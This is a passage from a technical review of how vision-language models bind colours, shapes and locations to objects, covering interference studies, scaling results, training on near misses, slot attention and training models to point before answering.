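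### Do overlapping codes cause the confusion?

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* tested the interference account in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with pictures of single letters in four shapes and four colours. For each of the 16 combinations, the study averaged the model's vectors over 81 locations, and it measured how similar each pair of averaged vectors was.

In a compositional code, a red L should be fairly similar to a red T and a blue L, but not to a blue T. In a conjunctive code, it should be equally similar to all three. The measured similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The two ideal patterns overlap because both treat each combination as identical to itself. If identical combinations score 1, those that share one feature score 0.5 and the rest score 0, a perfectly compositional code would also have a correlation of 0.63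 with the conjunctive pattern, so the measured 0.63 is not evidence of a conjunctive component.

LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B also fitted the compositional pattern better (0.83 against 0.56, and 0.62 against 0.46). But each picture contained only one object, so there was nothing to misbind, and averaging over locations removed the information that position IDs would use. A model that reused the same feature codes everywhere but kept objects perfectly separate by location would have produced the same similarities.

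Qwen2.5-VL gives more attention to distractors that share a feature with the target, and this finding is more directly relevant to misbinding. The study concludes that interference in attention causes binding errors, but this experiment only measured attention and didn't test whether changing it would change the errors. An efficient search would also give some extra attention to similar objects, as in Guided Search.

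Savietto and colleagues combined an intervention with a correlation. They averaged a model's image tokens for a concept such as "red", subtracted the average for all concepts and scaled the result to length one, which gave a concept vector. To test whether the model uses these vectors, they replaced one with another in every image token h:

h′ = h − (h·v_red)v_red + (h·v_red)v_blue

This edit removes however much red the token contains and adds the same amount of blue. After the edit, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose in a photograph as blue. Across 300 such edits with photographs, Qwen reported the new colour 84.7% of the time, InternVL2.5 88.4% and Gemma 3 95.7%. Edits using directions from a probe trained to detect colours worked only 3.7% of the time in Qwen and Gemma, which shows that a probe can find information in a form that the model doesn't use.

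The team also made vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape and used them to edit one object in a scene. An edit succeeded if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still described a third object correctly. Edits succeeded 78.1% of the time in Qwen, 75.3% in Gemma and 35.9% in InternVL. This is causal evidence that the vectors affect what a model reports, but not that overlap between vectors causes mistakes.

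That claim depends on a correlation. In a search task with 2 to 40 shapes, Savietto and colleagues grouped the pictures by how similar the target's vector was to that of the closest distractor. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. When the target was absent, the mistakes were reports of an object that wasn't there, as we would expect from illusory conjunctions.

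The correlations may exaggerate how well overlap predicts errors, because they compare averages for groups of pictures, which removes most of the variation between individual pictures. Larger displays are also more likely to contain a very similar distractor, so some of the effect could come from the number of objects. The vectors' similarity depended mainly on whether two objects shared a colour, a shape or neither. Much of the result may therefore repeat the finding that shared features make search harder, without showing that the angle between vectors causes the errors. A stronger test would be to push two concept vectors further apart inside the model and check whether the model makes fewer errors on the same pictures.

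A second task gives some evidence that the vectors add information. The models had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most like another colour. Overlap between concept vectors predicted their confidence better than distance on the colour wheel did (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, against 0.60 to 0.66). But the two measures predicted the models' choices about equally well, and the task didn't require joining a colour to a shape.

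### Location in models and in people

Position IDs give location a role much like the one it has in feature integration theory. In both people and these VLMs, location seems to connect features that are otherwise represented separately. Assouel and colleagues also point to Zenon Pylyshyn's visual indexing theory, which proposes that people track objects with indexes that don't describe what the objects look like.

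The errors may nevertheless begin at different stages. The location-uncertainty account attributes errors to imprecise registration of features, but in Cui and colleagues' pictures, the image tokens encoded each object's location almost perfectly. The blurring that Assouel and colleagues found was in the text tokens, after the model had tried to match a description to an object. Cui and colleagues' pictures had large, well-separated shapes, though, and the encoder's location information might be less reliable for a picture of a crowded street.

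Models may not show the human distance effect either. A position ID that means "second from the left" stays the same whether the next car is one metre away or ten. If such IDs cause most misbindings, a model should confuse objects that are next to each other in order, and the distance between them should matter little. But the encoder also supplies absolute position, so distance could still have some effect.

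Patient RM, who had trouble judging location and also misbound colours and letters, is an imperfect human parallel to a VLM without its encoder's layout, because the tasks differed. RM made errors when naming coloured letters, whereas Cui and colleagues asked the models about location itself. Removing the layout would make those questions harder even if the model still bound each colour to the right shape. It would be a closer parallel to remove the layout and ask the model what colour the circle is.

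Inserting the correct position ID is a little like showing a person where the target will appear. But the cue gives a person time to direct attention to that place before the display appears, while the edited model still receives every object at once. The model's attention heads can also look up several objects in parallel, because each description in the caption retrieves its own location within the same pass. In feature integration theory, by contrast, attention can bind features at only one location at a time.

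## Can bigger models, better training or new architectures bind features in a single pass?

A model that answers in one word has to do all its binding in a single pass. According to the interference account, a larger model should make fewer binding errors but still make some, because shared feature codes overlap at any model size. Training it on particular combinations should teach shortcuts that fail on new ones. On the sceptical view of the binding problem, a model misbinds mainly because it has seen too few examples, so broader training should be enough to fix the errors.

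The trade-off could be severe, according to the formulas from Nurisso and colleagues. To pick out one of ten items correctly 95% of the time, a system could treat only about 1% of all possible items as similar to any given one. It would then be only 51% accurate at judging which of two items is closer to a third, hardly better than guessing. Extra parameters help only if the model uses them to avoid this trade-off.

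### Larger models from the same family

The missing-object task from Assouel and colleagues allows two comparisons of size within a model family. The 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion parameters) differ mainly in their language model. On grids of objects with shared features, the 13B model scored about 14 percentage points higher. The 7B model scored 43 points lower on these grids than on grids of distinct objects, and the 13B model scored 34 points lower. In Qwen2.5-VL, the larger model had the larger drop, 39 points for the 7B model compared with 22 for the 3B. Two pairs of fairly small models can't establish a trend, but they show that a larger model isn't always less prone to this kind of error.

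*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) compared models that differ more in size and tested a different kind of binding, who does what to whom. Each of its 192 generated images shows a person in red and a person in blue, one of whom is doing something to the other, such as pushing, feeding or carrying them. The models answered three kinds of question with a single letter: who is acting in the picture, who is acting according to a sentence, and whether the sentence matches the picture. The sentences were in six languages, and half began with the person being acted on, as in "Blue is pushed by red", so a model couldn't rely on the first person named being the one acting.

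Qwen3-VL-8B identified the right person in 99.0% of the pictures and understood every Japanese sentence, but it was only 63.3% accurate at judging whether a picture matched a Japanese sentence that named the actor first. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect on all three tasks. InternVL3.5 improved similarly with size. The 8B version scored 54.5% on matching pictures with Japanese sentences that named the actor second, while the 38B version scored at least 90% on such sentences in every language.

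Much of this apparent binding failure, which disappears with size, was a bias towards saying yes. InternVL3.5-8B accepted 99.4% of the matching Japanese sentences and 90.3% of the mismatched ones. When Abtahi and Maksud used examples of other actions to set a higher threshold for a "yes", accuracy rose from 54.5% to 87.8%, so the smaller model evidently had most of the information it needed. Both 8B models could also tell who was acting in almost every picture, although InternVL struggled with chasing, which is hard to recognise in a still image. The larger models' main advantage was in comparing the picture with the sentence.

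Large models didn't always succeed either. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 18.8% on German sentences that named the actor second, and it misunderstood most of them even without a picture. Abtahi and Maksud caution that their comparisons don't separate the effect of model size from other differences between the models.

Another test shows that a prompt can do little within a single pass. Abtahi and Maksud told the models to identify the actor in the picture, then the actor in the sentence, and then compare them, but allowed only a one-letter answer, so the models could not write out the steps. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by about eight points on Japanese sentences that named the actor first.

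### Why newer models are a poor test of size

A newer model often receives a more detailed version of the image as well as having more parameters. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, separated these two effects in 26 Qwen and InternVL models with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They tested each model on four sets of high-resolution images at several image sizes and asked for one-letter answers. They then fitted the share of wrong answers, L, with the formula:

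L = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

N is the number of parameters in the language model, and R is the number of image tokens it receives. The constant e∞ is the error that would remain if both were unlimited, and the other constants describe how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as N and R grow.

For Qwen3-VL on one of the benchmarks, the fitted curve predicts an error rate of about 37.5% with 8 billion parameters and 1,135 image tokens. Quadrupling the parameters would lower that rate by about 2 percentage points, while quadrupling the image tokens would lower it by about 7. Someone comparing an old model with a newer one that has more parameters and also uses more image tokens could easily credit the wrong change.

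The effect of image size also depends on the model family. Enlarging the images from 224 to 2,048 pixels gave Qwen models 34 to 88 times as many tokens, depending on the model series and benchmark. InternVL models typically received only 1.22 times as many, because their number of tiles depends mainly on the image's shape. Zhao and colleagues add that larger models in a series often have a different image encoder or projection too, so even models released together may differ in more than language model size.

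Zhao and colleagues tracked accuracy on each question through all the models in a series, and in 31% of these cases it stayed below 20% at every size and resolution. The interference account would predict this pattern for binding errors, but the questions also covered reading, counting and reasoning about scenes. Models of every size would also score poorly on a question whose answer key was wrong. The result shows that some visual errors persist with scale, but not that misbinding is one of them.

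Models of the same size can also differ greatly. On questions about the colours of objects in photographs, Chodavarapu found that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 56.2% and LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 79.0%. LLaVA-NeXT processes the image at several resolutions, which may account for some of the improvement. Rewording the prompt raised the scores to 73.3% and 82.9%. The 17-point gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B was larger than the advantage of the larger LLaVA-1.5 over the smaller one on grids with shared features.

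Reasoning makes it even harder to compare generations of models. The strongest models Wick tested got 98% of 32-item conjunction searches right, but they could reason before answering, so this result doesn't show that they can bind features in a single pass.

### Where models stood in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, misbinding had become much less common in the best models but had not disappeared. In August, Xu and colleagues reported an average misbinding rate of 19.84% for five open models and 7.55% for two commercial ones. In November, Abtahi and Maksud reported generally high scores for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with some variation between languages. However, two people in different-coloured shirts are an easy scene, so a model that passes this test could still mix up the features of six parked cars.

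### Training on near misses

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried to improve CLIP's binding by retraining it with swapped captions as hard negatives, which are wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. The results were modest. In November 2026, Chodavarapu tested a similar method on whole VLMs, using CompHall, a benchmark of 2,860 multiple-choice questions.

The questions ask about attributes, spatial relations, counts and part-whole relations. Each has a right answer, a near miss and a more distant wrong answer. For "What color is the handle?", the right answer might be blue. The near miss is the colour of another object in the picture, such as green, and the distant answer is an unrelated colour. Before any extra training, near misses made up between 62% and 77% of each model's wrong answers to colour questions. The share fell to about half when the models were given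 only a grey image, so seeing the picture made them more likely to choose the near miss. With a different prompt, however, two of the three models somewhat preferred the near miss even without the picture.

The training gives each answer a score s, the average log-probability of its tokens, and penalises the model unless the right answer beats each wrong one by at least 0.5:

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − s(right) + s(wrong))

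If the right answer scores −0.4 and the wrong one −0.7, the gap is only 0.3 and the penalty is 0.2. A second term rewards the model for ranking the right answer first, and a third trains the model on the right answer in the ordinary way.

The first version of the method averaged the score over the whole input, and 97% of the positions it counted were image placeholders. This version damaged both LLaVA models. Chodavarapu corrected the method by scoring only the answer, then trained each model on about 2,000 questions, three times with different random seeds. The table gives accuracy on new questions, with accuracy on a grey image in brackets. Guessing would give 33%.

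| Question type | LLaVA-1.5-7B before | LLaVA-1.5-7B after | LLaVA-NeXT-7B before | LLaVA-NeXT-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 73.3 (50.5) | 72.4 (54.3) | 79.0 (51.4) | 79.0 (56.2) |
| Spatial relation | 41.2 (32.4) | 47.3 (48.0) | 44.6 (35.1) | 59.2 (43.7) |
| Counting | 32.4 (30.2) | 32.6 (25.7) | 36.7 (24.5) | 42.0 (23.7) |
| Part and whole | 71.0 (74.2) | 79.6 (80.6) | 77.4 (80.6) | 77.4 (76.3) |

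The training did not measurably improve either model's performance on attributes. Accuracy rose only on the grey image, which suggests that the models learned which colours are likely answers rather than how to find the right object. LLaVA-1.5's gain on spatial questions has the same explanation, since after training it did just as well without the picture. LLaVA-NeXT did learn to use the picture better for spatial relations and counting. Idefics2-8B, which has a different encoder and language model, barely changed overall.

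The near misses contributed little. Ordinary training on the right answers brought LLaVA-1.5 to 51.3% overall, and adding the other two terms raised that to 51.5%.

Chodavarapu then tested whether the spatial training carried over to CV-Bench, an independent benchmark, and asked each question with the answer options in both orders. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's spatial questions, where guessing would give 50%.

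| Model | Before | Trained on all types | Trained on spatial questions only | Trained on other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6 | 60.8 | 64.5 | 57.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8 | 85.9 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 66.1 |

All three models improved, and most of the improvement came from the spatial questions. LLaVA-NeXT also improved on directions it wasn't trained on. After training only on questions whose right answer was "left" or "right", its accuracy on "above" and "below" rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two thirds of the gain it made when training covered both pairs of directions. But when the format changed to true-or-false statements about spatial relations, LLaVA-NeXT gained only about 3 points, even after training on spatial questions alone, and the other two models gained nothing.

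These results only partly support the interference account. It predicts that narrow training generalises badly, which fits the results on attribute questions, but LLaVA-NeXT's spatial skill transferred to new pictures and new words. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* reports a clearer failure, in which models fine-tuned to answer directly learned to find a single target but did worse when several were present, even though more targets should have made the task easier.

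The sceptical view also remains possible, because 2,000 questions are very little training data for a model of this size. The test set had only 105 attribute questions, so Chodavarapu could have missed an improvement of a few points. The independent benchmarks tested spatial relations, counting and whether objects were present, so they couldn't show whether colour binding transferred.

### What pictures teach a language model

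Training on images can change how a language model binds information even when it later reads only text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen's VLMs did better than the language models they were built from on some text-only tasks. In one, the model read a long list of who likes which food and who lives in which city, then had to name the city where the person who likes oranges lives. Qwen3 averaged 48.2% and Qwen3-VL 63.5%. The gain was smaller for Qwen2.5, and Qwen2 hardly improved.

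To find out why, the team trained a small 12-layer transformer on a simpler version. The model might read "red circle, green triangle", then "circle is item a, triangle is item b", and have to say which item goes with red. There are two ways to make the link:

- **By order:** red is in the first pair, so the model fetches whatever shape came first.
- **By content:** red goes with circle, so the model looks for "circle", wherever it appears.

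Buzeta and colleagues call these positional and symbolic binding. "Positional" here refers to word order in a text, not to the position IDs that VLMs use to find objects in an image.

The small model reached perfect accuracy on lists of up to eight objects but averaged 37.2% on longer lists. The team then replaced the written descriptions with pictures of the coloured shapes, and later mixed text back in. The model still never saw more than eight objects during training, but its accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5%.

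The team tested which method the model used by copying its internal activity from one input into another, choosing pairs of inputs for which the two methods would give different answers. The model relied almost entirely on order before it was trained on pictures, and mostly on content afterwards. Buzeta and colleagues argue that the order shortcut fails with pictures because a red circle can appear anywhere in an image, so its place among the tokens no longer indicates which pair it belongs to.

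Training on images also makes the inputs longer, which might help by itself. When the team inserted meaningless tokens into the written lists, the text-only model improved to 57.5%, so longer inputs explain some of the gain. The model trained on images reached 83.6% with the same change.

In the full-sized Qwen models the shift was in the same direction but smaller. The ratio of symbolic to positional binding rose from 1.22 in Qwen2.5 to 1.28 in its VLM, and from 1.82 in Qwen3 to 2.46 in its VLM. *Seeing to Generalize* also found that the VLMs' vectors for a shape's name contained more information about its colour. But the researchers could not trace the whole mechanism in models this large.

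These tests show that the same network can bind in different ways depending on its training, which counts against the idea that its architecture alone determines how well it binds. However, none of them measured misbinding in a picture. A model that matches by content could still confuse two red objects, since both match the word "red".

### Learning a rule instead of a list

The best evidence that training can be enough comes from small encoders that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch. Once their training covered enough combinations, the encoders could recognise others they had never seen. Each had only about 20 million parameters, so the change came from the range of examples rather than model size. In further experiments, encoders that learned from pixels, including noisy and partly hidden objects, also learned a simple binding rule.

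The way these encoders succeeded fits neither theory well. On the sceptical view, most errors should occur on unfamiliar combinations, but the trained encoders handled these almost perfectly. The encoders also did not give each combination its own code, which Campbell and colleagues would expect from the interference account. Across about 500 trained models, those whose vectors best fitted a product of reusable feature vectors also tended to generalise best.

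A product still leaves some interference, because overlapping feature vectors make the lookup less accurate, and each additional object makes it worse. Uselis and colleagues tested scenes with at most two objects, where this would hardly matter. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images without learning such a rule, so a large amount of data alone is evidently not enough. The training examples must also make the rule useful, which captions rarely do.

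### Giving each object its own slot

Object-centric designs build the separation of objects into the network. In slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, a small set of vectors called slots compete for the parts of an image. Each slot j has a query vector qⱼ, and each patch i has a key vector kᵢ. The share of patch i that goes to slot j is:

exp(qⱼ·kᵢ) / Σₗ exp(qₗ·kᵢ)

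Each patch's shares add up to one across the slots. If a patch of a red car scores 2 with the first slot and 0 with the second, 88% of it goes to the first and 12% to the second. In an ordinary attention layer, each query's weights add up to one across the patches instead, so two queries can both put nearly all their weight on the same car.

Each slot then averages the patches in proportion to its shares and updates itself with the result. The network repeats this a few times within one pass, usually dividing the patches more sharply each time. Ideally, one slot ends up with all the red car's features and another with all the white car's. The model never adds the two sets together, so the pairings are preserved. But if two cars end up in the same slot, the original binding problem returns. The designer also has to choose the number of slots in advance.

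In 2025, Rim Assouel and colleagues applied this idea to CLIP in *Object-Centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining*. Their model breaks a caption into objects and relations and matches each object to a slot, so it compares "red car" with one part of the image instead of the whole caption with the whole image. They reported better matching for scenes with several objects, without using hard negatives. The method addresses the weakness of CLIP's single summary vector, which VLMs that read patch tokens don't rely on.

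Slots have a weaker record at large scale. Huang and colleagues suggest that early slot models and other architectures built for binding may be worse at learning features, possibly because their structure scales poorly, but they don't test this. The widely used open VLMs that Chodavarapu reviews have no component designed for binding. One of them, Idefics2, condenses the image into a fixed set of vectors, but those vectors don't compete for patches. It did no better on attribute questions than LLaVA-NeXT.

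It is also unclear how much slots would help a current VLM. In clear pictures, the patch tokens already contain most of the binding information, and the errors seem to arise mainly when the language model retrieves it. Slots might make that step easier, because the model would choose among ten or twenty objects instead of hundreds of patches, but it could still choose the wrong slot.

### The comparison that would settle it

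The evidence suggests that better training improves single-pass binding more reliably than larger models do. Small encoders learned a general rule from the right examples, while larger models from the same family improved unevenly, and some of their improvement had little to do with vision. These results fit the sceptical view better than the prediction that errors must persist, but only for scenes with a few objects. In crowded scenes where objects share features, every VLM that Assouel and colleagues tested still lost accuracy, as the interference account predicts.

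A decisive test would train several sizes of one model on the same data, with the same encoder and image resolution, and allow only one-word answers. The test pictures would all contain the same number of objects but vary in how many features those objects shared, and some would show combinations missing from the training data. The researchers would record which object each wrong colour came from, then repeat the experiment with one model size and a wider range of training combinations. If the extra errors caused by shared features levelled off above zero as models grew and training broadened, interference would be the better explanation. If broader training removed those errors even for new combinations in crowded scenes, the limit would lie in what models have learned.

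## Does handling objects one at a time cure misbinding?

Most theories of binding predict fewer errors when a system handles one object at a time, because no other object's features compete for attention, enhanced firing or shared codes. The sceptics also expect some benefit, but mainly for unusual combinations.

However, having fewer objects makes nearly any visual task easier, whether or not binding was the problem. Accuracy rises with fewer items even in the simple formula from Nurisso and colleagues, where no attributes move between objects. It therefore matters whether the researchers separated the objects for the model, as in some experiments, or the model learned to do it itself, as in others.

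### Splitting the picture

Campbell and colleagues gave four models 200 analogy problems, each with a source pair of coloured shapes and two target pairs. For example, if the two source shapes match but their colours differ, the same is true of the correct target pair. The wrong pair shares only one of those relations. The models saw all three pairs in one image or each pair in its own image. In separate tests, they had to name every feature, one feature of a particular object, or the relations within a pair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one image and then with three.

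| Model | Analogy | Every feature | One object's feature | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91 → 99 | 85 → 100 | 95 → 98 | 80 → 91 |
| GPT-4o | 99 → 100 | 97 → 100 | 86 → 94 | 88 → 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 92 → 99 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 81 → 83 | 84 → 89 |

GPT-4v's score for naming every feature rose from 85% to 100% when each pair was shown in its own image, as we would expect if other pairs had been interfering. But each object may also have received more image tokens, which would help if the model had just misread the object.

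Gemini named every feature correctly even in the single image, yet it solved only 56% of the analogies, where guessing would give 50%. Splitting the image made no reliable difference, so something other than naming the features must have limited its accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini were also worse at naming one feature of a particular object than at naming all the features, possibly because they had trouble finding that object.

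### Drawing lines and numbers

*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* kept every object in the same picture, but drew three horizontal lines across it, numbered the four rows, and told the model to scan row by row. The table shows average results for flat pictures before and after this change. The search score combines accuracy on pictures with and without a target.

| Model | Search score | Counting, % | Description errors | Spatial questions, % |
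|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.73 | 12.0 → 38.8 | 1.94 → 1.62 | 43.0 → 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.34 → 0.66 | 8.5 → 10.7 | 3.01 → 2.20 | 34.2 → 36.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 → 0.02 | 6.3 → 19.1 | 3.65 → 4.39 | 29.5 → 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 → 0.40 | 5.8 → 40.8 | 8.12 → 7.39 | 48.5 → 50.0 |

Of the four tasks, the description task comes closest to testing binding directly, because the model has to say which colour goes with which shape. The gains there were modest, and Llama got worse. In three-dimensional scenes, GPT-4o's descriptions did not improve. The score adds two points for each missing object and only one for a wrong colour or shape, so some of the improvement may come from models leaving out fewer objects.

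Counting improved most for GPT-4o and Qwen, but further tests on GPT-4o suggest that the row numbers mattered more than the lines. Without them, its counting accuracy fell from 31.6% to 19.1%, close to the 16.9% it scored on unmarked pictures. Numbered rows let a model write a subtotal for each row, which helps with arithmetic as much as with vision. Columns and grids didn't improve counting and made descriptions worse, but in the search task every arrangement of lines helped about equally.

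Prompting GPT-4o with "Let's think step by step" helped it less than the lines did. In another test, GPT-4o described pictures less accurately when told to imagine the four rows than when the rows were marked in the picture. The lines had mixed effects on photographs. GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 29.8% to 35.7%, but Qwen's accuracy fell slightly on both counting and spatial questions.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, object that the earlier study changed the picture and the instructions together. They kept the question fixed and changed only the marks on the picture. When they printed a number beside every shape, five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, became 6.0 to 17.5 percentage points more accurate at counting one kind of shape. Shading the shapes raised accuracy by only 1.7 points on average, and grid lines reduced it by 4.1,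 so extra marks alone don't explain the benefit. Numbering helped at every model size tested, adding 9.0 to 23.5 points across six Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 235 billion parameters.

The models' written answers help to explain this. When the shapes were not numbered, 84.5% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers either referred to them in vague terms, such as "on the left side", or gave no clear way to tell them apart. In one case it counted the same ellipse twice. When the shapes were numbered, 86% of its answers used the numbers. A model that describes objects one at a time evidently needs a way to identify each one, or the listing itself causes errors. But none of the five tasks in this study required the models to attach a colour to a shape.

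### Learning to point

Coordinates can identify every object without any marks on the picture. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* compared two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one trained to answer immediately and one trained to write each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour, before answering. For visual search, both versions were trained on 2,000 pictures of 50 coloured letters, each with at most one target.

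The table below shows one training example for the pointing version, with a blue H as the target. The coordinates appear to be percentages of the picture's width and height.

| Step | Across | Down | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 83.2 | blue F |
| 2 | 5.1 | 27.7 | blue F |
| 3 | 8.6 | 46.9 | blue F |
| 4 | 8.6 | 93.4 | blue F |
| 5 | 9.0 | 70.7 | blue F |
| 6 | 9.4 | 58.6 | blue F |
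| 7 | 16.4 | 20.3 | blue H |
| Answer | | | True |

The list goes from left to right and stops at the first blue H, so it covers only seven of the letters. The direct version received only the words "blue H" and the answer.

The researchers tested both versions on ten combinations of colour and letter that had never been targets in training. Both were nearly perfect when a picture contained one target, so new combinations alone did not make the direct version fail. It failed when there were more targets, while the pointing version still did well. The direct version had apparently learned some regularity of pictures with a single target.

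This is a weak test of new combinations, because some of the combinations tested had already appeared in training as distractors. The example above lists six blue Fs, and a blue F is one of the ten test targets, so the pointing version had been trained to describe blue Fs, though never to search for one.

In a counting task, both versions were trained on pictures with up to ten objects and tested on pictures with 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to zero on the larger groups, while the pointing version generalised well. The pointing version also worked well when the objects in the test pictures were more or less varied than those in the training pictures. Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed similar trends.

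Part of this difference may have little to do with vision. During training, the right answer was never more than ten, so the direct version may have learned not to give larger numbers. The pointing version numbers its coordinates as it goes, so it can copy the last number as its answer.

### How the model keeps its place

To see what happens inside a model while it points, the researchers studied Molmo-7B, an open model whose developers had already trained it to do so. Each time Molmo wrote an object's coordinates, they calculated the centre of its attention on the image:

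x̄ = Σ x·A(x, y) / Σ A(x, y)

A(x, y) is the attention weight on the tile at that position, and the vertical centre has the same form. In layer 19, the centre closely matched the coordinates Molmo was writing. The training had covered only the text, so the model learned to match its attention to the text without direct instruction.

The calculation leaves out every tile with less than 90% of the highest weight, so it shows where attention peaks but not how much goes elsewhere. If one tile had 10% of the attention and 45 others had 2% each, the centre would fall exactly on the first tile. A separate measurement in Qwen2.5-VL gives better evidence of how attention is divided. After learning to point, the model gave the target more attention and the distractors much less.

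The team then tested whether attention determines the coordinates. While Molmo was writing one object's location, they replaced its attention map with the map from another object. This shifted the answer towards the other object's coordinates. The effect was strongest in layer 19, where it came from a particular set of attention heads that they call search heads. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads, and blocking even a few of them from attending to the image substantially reduced its accuracy, while blocking random heads made little difference.

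These swaps also show how Molmo avoids counting the same object twice. Suppose it would normally visit objects 1 to 10 in order, and the researchers swap the attention maps for objects 3 and 6. The table applies the reported pattern to this example.

| Change | Order of objects |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 … |
| Object 6's map at step 3 | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 … |
| Object 3's map at step 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 3, 6, 7 … |
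| Both | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 3, then onwards from 8 |

When the researchers sent Molmo back to object 3, it didn't continue with object 4, so it must have kept some record of its progress. It seems to keep its place in a fixed order, since all three swaps fit a simple rule of continuing from the furthest object reached so far. If it had kept a full record of which objects it had counted, it would have gone back for objects 3, 4 and 5 in the second row, but it skipped them.

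A version of Qwen2.5-VL that learned to list objects in random order can't rely on such a rule. It was robust to swapped attention, perhaps because it checked the coordinates it had already written, but it was no more accurate than the version with a fixed order.

### Do the extra tokens explain the gain?

A pointing model runs the network many more times than a direct one, which might help regardless of what it writes. To test this, the researchers trained other versions of the model to write a row of dots before answering, or to describe each object with dots in place of its coordinates. Another version wrote the same descriptions and coordinates, but put each description first. The model did best when it wrote the coordinates immediately before the description. A longer prompt didn't fix the direct version's problem either.

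The reversed order is the most useful control because it keeps the content and length the same. If only extra computation mattered, the order should make no difference. The result also fits Assouel and colleagues' finding that VLMs internally select an object's location and then retrieve its features. Writing the location first may make that selection more precise.

Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, obtained similar results in a study of counting. They trained four models on pictures of one to nine objects and tested them on pictures of 10 to 18. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the larger groups. For the last column, a program counted the points the model wrote and ignored the model's own total.

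| Model | Trained to answer directly | Trained to point, model's total | Trained to point, program's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.9 | 19.4 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 | 46.2 | 95.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 30.2 | 72.2 | 92.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.5 | 97.3 | 97.9 |

Training the models to write an X in place of each coordinate lowered their scores by between 60.5 and 91.4 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the largest drop, partly because it tended to keep writing X's. A row of X's doesn't show which objects remain, so this control removes the model's way of tracking its progress as well as its information about location.

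The smaller Qwen model often found the right number of objects and then gave a total that didn't match its own list. The total also depended almost entirely on text. When Alghisi and colleagues supplied the correct coordinates and replaced the picture with a black one, accuracy changed by less than two points. Pointing can greatly improve performance on this task, but illusory conjunctions of colour and shape are impossible in it because each picture contained only objects of the kind the question asked about, with no other colours or shapes.

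### From training exercises to photographs

Prompting alone doesn't give models this skill. Without special training, all five models that Alghisi and colleagues tested became less accurate when they had to point before counting. InternVL3.5's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 24.4%. Results were similarly uneven when Xu and colleagues asked models to list the objects in a row before answering.

The training requires examples that give the correct location and description of every object. A program can easily produce these for pictures it draws, but photographs need human labels. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* acknowledges that this kind of training is unlikely to be practical for a broad range of tasks.

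Pointing also helps much less on real scenes. Alghisi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on nearly 22,000 photographs of up to ten household objects, which researchers had added to the scene one by one. The pointing version generalised to larger groups better than the direct version, but both had difficulty even with the numbers they had trained on. For groups of 11 to 20, the best result was 33.5%, even when a program counted the points. Some of those objects were stacked or partly hidden, and a model can't point to an object it hasn't separated from its neighbour.

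Handling objects one at a time takes more tokens as the number of objects grows. If each entry in a search list takes about 30 tokens, a model needs around 1,500 to confirm that none of 50 letters is the target. Errors also accumulate. If they are independent, a model that describes each letter correctly 98% of the time will produce a perfect list of 50 only 36% of the time. Serial processing therefore works only if the model is already very accurate on individual objects.

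### Learning where to zoom

Reinforcement learning can reduce the need for detailed training examples because it rewards correct answers without specifying the steps to reach them. Several groups used it in 2026 to train models to use a zoom tool. The model selects a region of the picture, receives an enlarged crop, and then either selects another region or answers.

Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* that ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a hard set of searches for small details from 42.5% to only 50.0%. Before this training, about three quarters of the model's failures involved giving up or answering too soon. So when the model answered wrongly during training, the researchers deleted the answer, kept the record of earlier crops, added a sentence about looking in a different region and required another zoom. The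 model also learned to judge whether its own answers needed another attempt, and accuracy rose to 66.0%.

Making the search longer did not by itself improve accuracy. When Sarch and colleagues forced the ordinarily trained model to use every available turn, its accuracy across all difficulty levels went from 62.7% to 62.3%. The content of the crops also matters. *VisualNeedle* (2026) replaced the crops that models requested with random regions that left out the target. Accuracy fell to 10.3% and 13.3% in two tests, below the 14.3% and 16.3% that the models scored without a zoom tool.

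Trained models can sometimes recover from looking in the wrong place. In one example from *ZoomLynx* (2026), the researchers forced the first crop to miss the door number that the question asked about. The original model stayed near the crop and misread the number, while the version trained by reinforcement learning moved to the right part of the wall and read it correctly. This kind of recovery corrects the choice of target, so it could reduce apparent misbinding even if binding itself doesn't improve.

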